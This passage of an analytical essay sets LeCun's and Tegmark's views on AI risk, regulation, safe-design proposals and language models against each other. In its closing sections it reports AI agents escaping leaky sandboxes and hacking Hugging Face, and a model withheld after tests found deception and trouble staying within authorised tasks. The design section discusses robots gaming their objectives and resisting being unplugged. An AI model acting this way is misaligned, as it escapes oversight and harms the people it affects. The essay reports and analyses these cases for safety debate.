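LeCun wrote in his post of 29 October that very few of his academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios, and that Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell were exceptions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey under way that same month, found wider concern among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent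 chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer was 5 percent on some wordings and 10 percent on another.

LeCun was right if believing in a doomsday scenario means expecting it to happen, because most respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But Tegmark and Bengio had said only that extinction was likely enough to act on, not that it was the most likely outcome, and a large share of respondents gave estimates that support them. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part, so worried researchers may be overrepresented, but the bias would have to be enormous to turn "very few" into 40 percent. The survey does not test LeCun's other claim, that most academics favoured open research.

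Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a much smaller group of 111 AI experts. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for Tegmark and Bengio's argument about self-preservation. These figures show that concern is common among researchers, but many have not studied the arguments.

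### The AI Act and the quarrel of November 2023

The European Union was then finishing its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted it to cover foundation models, which other companies can adapt for many purposes. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected this and proposed that the models' makers regulate themselves. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under their proposal, strict rules would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. LeCun drew a similar line between products and research.

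Tegmark called the change a "last-second attempt by big tech" that would make the Act a laughing stock. LeCun answered that the fight was between open and closed AI, with Meta, IBM, Mistral and the startups on the open side. He also took part in the lobbying. In June he had signed an open letter against the draft rules, and now he signed an op-ed with Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and more than 150 others. The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* describes O as a co-founding adviser to Mistral, and Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says he played a key role in turning the French government against the rules.

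Late that month the argument spread on X, and Hinton and Ng joined in. Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, says they fought over regulation and whether language models understand anything. On 26 November Tegmark told O that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old ministries. O responded angrily, and LeCun defended him against what LeCun called "ignominious accusations of corruption". Marcus thought LeCun had the stronger argument against Hinton about understanding, and that Tegmark was right about nearly everything to do with regulation. O's move from minister to lobbyist was fair to criticise, but it doesn't show that his view of the Act was wrong.

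The negotiations also tested LeCun's theory of regulatory capture. If the big closed companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed the Parliament's proposal. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found Big Tech lobbying to avoid or limit the rules for foundation models. LeCun's suspicion had some basis, since Altman had asked the US Senate in May to license the most powerful models. However, the companies seem to have supported regulation more in speeches than when laws were being drafted. Marcus, Bengio and Hinton also signed letters in favour of rules that, by one letter's estimate, would affect fewer than 20 developers, which would have put the burden on large companies and spared most startups.

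Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on 8 December. LeCun praised the three governments for defending open source but complained that foundation models had been "added late in the text". Marcus pointed out in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* that the French government itself had proposed covering them in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

The final Act took effect in stages from August 2024 and partially exempts open models. Their makers can skip some technical documentation but must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Companies must test those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Meta reported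 using 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. Llama's licence also does not count as open source under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, because it limits the number of users.

LeCun had opposed computing thresholds and rules for general models, and the Act has both. But it exempts models while companies use them only for research, and its main duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, which is roughly where he had said regulation should start.

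### California's bill in 2024

The two sides disagreed again over SB 1047, a California bill on models that used more than 10^26 calculations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut it down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported the bill. LeCun criticised its supporters the day after Hinton endorsed it. Longterm Wiki's profile of LeCun quotes his warning of "apocalyptic consequences on the AI ecosystem". He said that without open models there would be no AI startups and no academic research on large models.

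No Llama model that Meta had released by then was large enough for the bill to cover. A startup that adapted someone else's large model would have become responsible for it only after spending $10 million on the work, and the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer still controlled. LeCun's one good argument was that Meta might stop releasing its largest future models for fear of being sued over what strangers did with them, and startups and universities would then lose the use of those models. That would have been a real loss, but calling it "apocalyptic" was inconsistent with his accusing others of fear-mongering.

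The bill is also poor evidence for regulatory capture, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. LeCun had long made the same objection to such laws.

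### Open models since then

Meta has become more cautious about openness. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the licence excluded people and companies based in the European Union from the versions that handle images. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments. LeCun had made the same argument in 2023, but for models that people could download and keep, whereas a company can make an AI available to everyone and still run it on its own servers.

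The charge of regulatory capture is better supported now than it was in 2023. LeCun repeated it in November 2025, shortly before he left Meta, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. He accused the company of using questionable studies to frighten legislators into rules against open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to gain from such scrutiny. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese developers, but did not support a complete ban on open models.

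LeCun had predicted on 14 October 2023 that open models would "soon become unbeatable. Period." A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, asked whether they would be clearly more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones by the end of 2025. It resolved to "no". The judge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was not a neutral party, but later ratings support his judgment about power. Open models came close in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but ratings charted by the investor Tunguz show closed models pulling ahead again in 2026. Chinese developers continued to compete in July of that year, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

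LeCun had reasoned that no laboratory could stay both closed and ahead for long, because people change jobs and take ideas with them. That helps to explain how open models came so close to closed ones in 2025, but the closed laboratories have kept finding new ideas while the old ones spread. The narrow gap is also awkward for Tegmark, because if a closed model can do something dangerous, governments and companies may have only a limited time to prepare before anyone can download a model that does the same. Rules that bind only American companies would not lengthen that time much, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese. In 2023 LeCun had named China alongside the West Coast as a place where a few companies might take control of everyone's AI. By June 2026, TechCentral.ie reports, he was praising Chinese developers for their openness and calling the closed American models fundamentally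 flawed.

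## Two proposals for safe machines and LeCun's forecast about language models

LeCun's low opinion of language models was also part of his case on safety. In the June 2023 interview that The Hub published, he called autoregressive language models, which produce text one word at a time, "intrinsically unsafe". He said they would remain unsafe even if making them bigger produced human-level intelligence, which he did not believe was possible. He bet that they would disappear within five years as developers replaced them with machines that are easier to control and can reason and plan.

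LeCun and Tegmark therefore agreed that a human-level language model would be dangerous. LeCun was calm because he expected developers to build something else first. If he was wrong about that, his statements about the danger support Tegmark's position.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun had already sketched the replacement in 2022. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* described a machine with six parts. Perception estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change if the machine took a particular action. A cost module gives each predicted state a single number, which is higher for worse states. An actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task. The machine carries out the first action of the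 best sequence, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control. LeCun wanted the machine to learn its world model mostly by watching.

Part of the cost is hard-wired, so learning cannot change it. LeCun later divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which penalise harm. LeCun (2023), in slides for a talk at MIT a month after the Munk Debate, applied the guardrails to every step of a plan, so a plan that passes through a harmful state scores badly even if it ends well. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, used the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. A high-level planner sets the goal of getting to an airport, a lower one sets the goal of getting a taxi, and the lowest gets him down to the street. Guardrails apply at every level.

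Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of boiling soup to the table while a child plays on the floor. It loses 1 point for each second it takes, 1,000 for bringing the pan within a metre of a person, and 60 for leaving the soup on the stove. The straight route takes 10 seconds but passes the child, so the robot would lose 1,010 points. Going round the sofa takes 18 seconds and would lose it only 18, so it takes that route.

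However, the world model cannot predict with certainty where the child will be. If there is a 1 percent chance that the child runs behind the sofa, the average cost of that route rises to 28, which is still better than leaving the soup. In the worst case the route costs 1,018, so a robot that plans for the worst case would never set off. LeCun's 2024 slides allow planning for either the average or the worst case, and designers would have to decide how much risk to accept.

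In LeCun's machine, the aims are in one place, where engineers can find and rewrite them, and the machine checks each plan before acting on it. This is an advantage over a language model, whose aims, if it has any, are somewhere among billions of parameters, where developers can adjust them only indirectly, with more training. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun described systems like his as safe "by design", whereas developers have to make language models safe by fine-tuning.

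### Whether the machine would have good motives

Steven Byrnes, who had reviewed the Munk Debate, argued that LeCun had explained how such a machine would pursue its aims but not how to give it good ones. LeCun's 2022 paper covers this in a few phrases, where he suggested that the hard-wired cost might reward a robot for having a full supply of energy or for perceiving joy in nearby humans. But a robot rewarded for a full battery has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Rewarding it for perceiving joy requires some way to recognise joy, and Byrnes guessed that LeCun would train a network on examples labelled by people. The robot might then get the best score from that network by drugging people to keep them constantly delighted.

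The planner makes this kind of mistake more likely because it searches for whatever scores best. In the soup example, the robot could spend 5 seconds shutting the child in another room and then take the straight route. That plan loses 15 points, fewer than any other, and breaks no rule. The designers can add a rule against this once they think of it, and in a kitchen they might eventually think of everything important. A machine clever enough to invent new technology could choose from far more plans, including many that no designer had imagined.

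LeCun might reply that engineers would find these gaps in weak machines and close them before building stronger ones. That would catch the robot that shuts children away, but not a plan that only a stronger machine could think of. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, an online reply to Byrnes whose title refers to LeCun's proposed type of world model, suggests changes to the design that might solve the problem, such as adding a network that translates the machine's predictions into plain text so that people can read a plan before approving it. This would help with short plans. But LeCun wants the hard-wired cost to stay fixed while the world model keeps learning, and if the model changes how it represents a person, a fixed rule about people may stop working.

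Byrnes thought the problem could be solved. Human brains work somewhat like LeCun's design, and many humans are kind, so some set of hard-wired drives must be able to produce kindness. But he thought nobody yet understood those drives in enough detail to build them.

### Tegmark's provably safe systems

Tegmark wanted a guarantee of safety that did not depend on trusting the machine's goals. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful computers should run only programs that carry a mathematical proof that they obey a set of safety rules. Other dangerous equipment, such as machines that make DNA, would also need a proof of safety before starting a job.

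The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A program of only 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as they kept control of the checker, because even a superintelligent machine cannot prove something false.

Finding a proof is a search through possibilities that multiply with every step, so it helps to break a proof into parts. If each step has two options, a 40-step proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have only about 2 million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become much better than people at this kind of search. Their forecast has held up well. By late 2026, AI was writing machine-checked proofs of difficult theorems and of security properties in real software.

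Tegmark and Omohundro expected the finished programs to be ordinary code, because they considered neural networks too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and then that network or another AI would turn what it had learned into code. They admitted that a network might need human-level intelligence to convert its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers thought it would be too late by the time networks reached that level.

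Writing the rules is harder than checking the proofs. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password. Specifying that a DNA machine must never make anything dangerous would require a precise account of what each sequence does inside a human body, which biologists don't have. The authors put off specifying "don't drive humanity extinct" and started with easier problems, such as computer security. They also wanted formal models of the hardware and of everything an attacker might do to it.

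A proof about the physical world is only as reliable as its assumptions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised this objection before Tegmark and Omohundro published their proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as doubting that anyone could prove in advance that a real machine would stay close to its original goal, and warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when theories of physics change. A more ordinary problem is that engineers might model a chip correctly but overlook a way of tampering with it.

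Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach the only path to controllable AI. They supported this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a formal theory has a proof. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reasoned, if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a clever enough machine may find it. The argument is correct for a rule that somebody has written down, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It does not show that the written rules cover every way people might come to harm.

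Both men's proposals need someone to write down what counts as harm. Tegmark's would give much better assurance that the machine obeys the rules, because LeCun's guardrails depend on a learned world model that may predict wrongly. But Tegmark's needs every maker of powerful chips to cooperate, and chips already sold could still run any program. It would also restrict what people could do with the open models that LeCun was defending, since new chips would run only approved programs.

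### The maps inside Llama 2

Tegmark's plan depended on researchers finding a way to identify what a neural network has learned. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried this on Llama 2 in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Their results are also relevant to LeCun's claim that language models have little knowledge of the world that words describe.

They fed the model the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded its internal activity at the end of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in that activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict the place's latitude and longitude. On names not used for fitting, the probe for the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. A more flexible probe reached 93 percent, so most of the information was in a simple form.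 The linear probe accounted for only 36 percent of the variation for places within New York City, and 84 percent for the years in which historical figures died.

The model might have stored only which country each place is in, and the probe might have learned where the countries are. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured what percentage of the probe's guesses for other places landed closer to its true location than the guess for the place itself. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The average rose from 7 percent to 16 percent for places in the countries they had left out. The probe usually put a missing country in the right direction but not the right spot, which they considered weak evidence that the model itself represented where places are.

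A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this in a smaller Llama 2, they set a single neuron that tracked release dates to different values while the model was completing the year of a famous song, film or book. This changed the decade the model predicted, so the neuron does affect what the model writes.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis "utterly disagreed" with the study. Sceptics reasonably argue that writers tend to mention neighbouring places together, so a model can pick up geography from patterns in text. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research that recovered the rough positions of a few hundred cities from such patterns. But this only explains where the model's map came from; the model would still have one, as would a person who drew a map entirely from travellers' letters.

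The study is good evidence against the idea that language models learn only which words go together. It is much weaker evidence against LeCun, who wants a world model that predicts the results of the machine's actions. A map of cities does not predict what happens to a glass when someone pushes it off a table. Gurnee and Tegmark accepted this limit and described their maps as basic ingredients of a fuller model.

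### The five-year bet so far

LeCun's bet runs until June 2028. As of December 2026, the leading AI systems are still language models. Many now reason at length and use tools, but they still write one word fragment, or token, at a time.

LeCun's 2024 slides include a mathematical argument that this could not work. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. He concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

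The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. A model can run its own code and repair it when it fails, so only the errors it never fixes should count. The research group METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time can make a fatal error on only about one token in 144,000, and LeCun's argument gave no reason to expect a rate that low.

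LeCun has changed some of his claims. In 2024 he said language models were bad at reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) instead asked why AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table. That was a fair question in April 2026, since METR's tasks mostly involve software rather than housework. But the question is about physical tasks that language models cannot yet do, whereas he had bet that language models would disappear.

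LeCun has also greatly reduced his estimate of how much more data a child takes in than a language model. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old had taken in 50 times as much. In his 2026 figures, the child had taken in only about 20 percent more. Training sets had grown, but most of the change came from LeCun cutting his estimate of how much data each optic nerve fibre carries, from 10 bytes a second to 1.

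After leaving Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs, named after "advanced machine intelligence", to build his alternative. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, describes it as a Paris company making world models for industry. LeCun proposes using them, for example, to learn how an aircraft engine behaves from its more than 1,000 sensors. In his slides, he presents the same guardrails as in 2024, advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, and says the company hopes to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". He now has a financial interest in his bet succeeding, and language-model companies have the opposite interest. His team has used learned world models to plan robot movements, but no such model has replaced language models in the work they already do.

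The forecasts Tegmark used have problems too. In June 2023 he told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman AI within two years, or even one, but it did not arrive in that time. He was reporting other people's opinions, but he used them to argue that the danger was "very imminent". His paper with Omohundro cited forecasts of human-level AI by 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, and those dates have not arrived yet. LeCun's timetable is no longer very different. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he has said that human-level AI could arrive in 5 to 10 years, probably through designs other than language models.

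### Sandboxes and stopping

In 2023 LeCun also said that early systems would run in a sandbox, and that people would not build AI if they could not make it safe. In 2026 agents got out of their test environments, and in July some of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) asked him about such incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed poor oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, called the incidents "totally preventable", and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

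LeCun may be right that better security would have prevented the incidents. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher also complained that the laboratories understood too little about security. The incidents did limited damage and taught engineers something, as LeCun would expect from his idea of gradual improvement. But in 2023 he expected people to stay in control of smarter machines because of the sandbox. If the richest AI companies build bad sandboxes for today's agents, he needs some reason to think they will build good ones for stronger agents. His remark about the agents doing what people asked is not very reassuring either. He presumably did not mean that OpenAI had asked them to hack Hugging Face, and Bengio had warned at the debate about machines that carry out their tasks in ways nobody wanted.

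LeCun's opinion of language models also seems to have softened. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that developers could fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers (reported by 박, 2026, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In 2024 he had written that they "are not controllable" and that safety had to come from the design. The statements do not quite contradict each other, because refusing a dangerous question is narrower than controlling an agent. But if language models are as hard to control as he used to say, their continued success gives him more reason to worry, and he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all".

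His prediction that builders would stop has been more accurate. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The tests found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Many of LeCun's critics would not have expected a company to hold back a model in such a competitive market. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

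But OpenAI had already built the model when it stopped the release. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) mentions two people who had spoken publicly in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

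LeCun attributed such fears to "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. Some of the employees may belong to it, but that does not show whether their tests are wrong. Both companies are still training new models, and even an unreleased model can do harm, since an agent can escape from a badly built sandbox.
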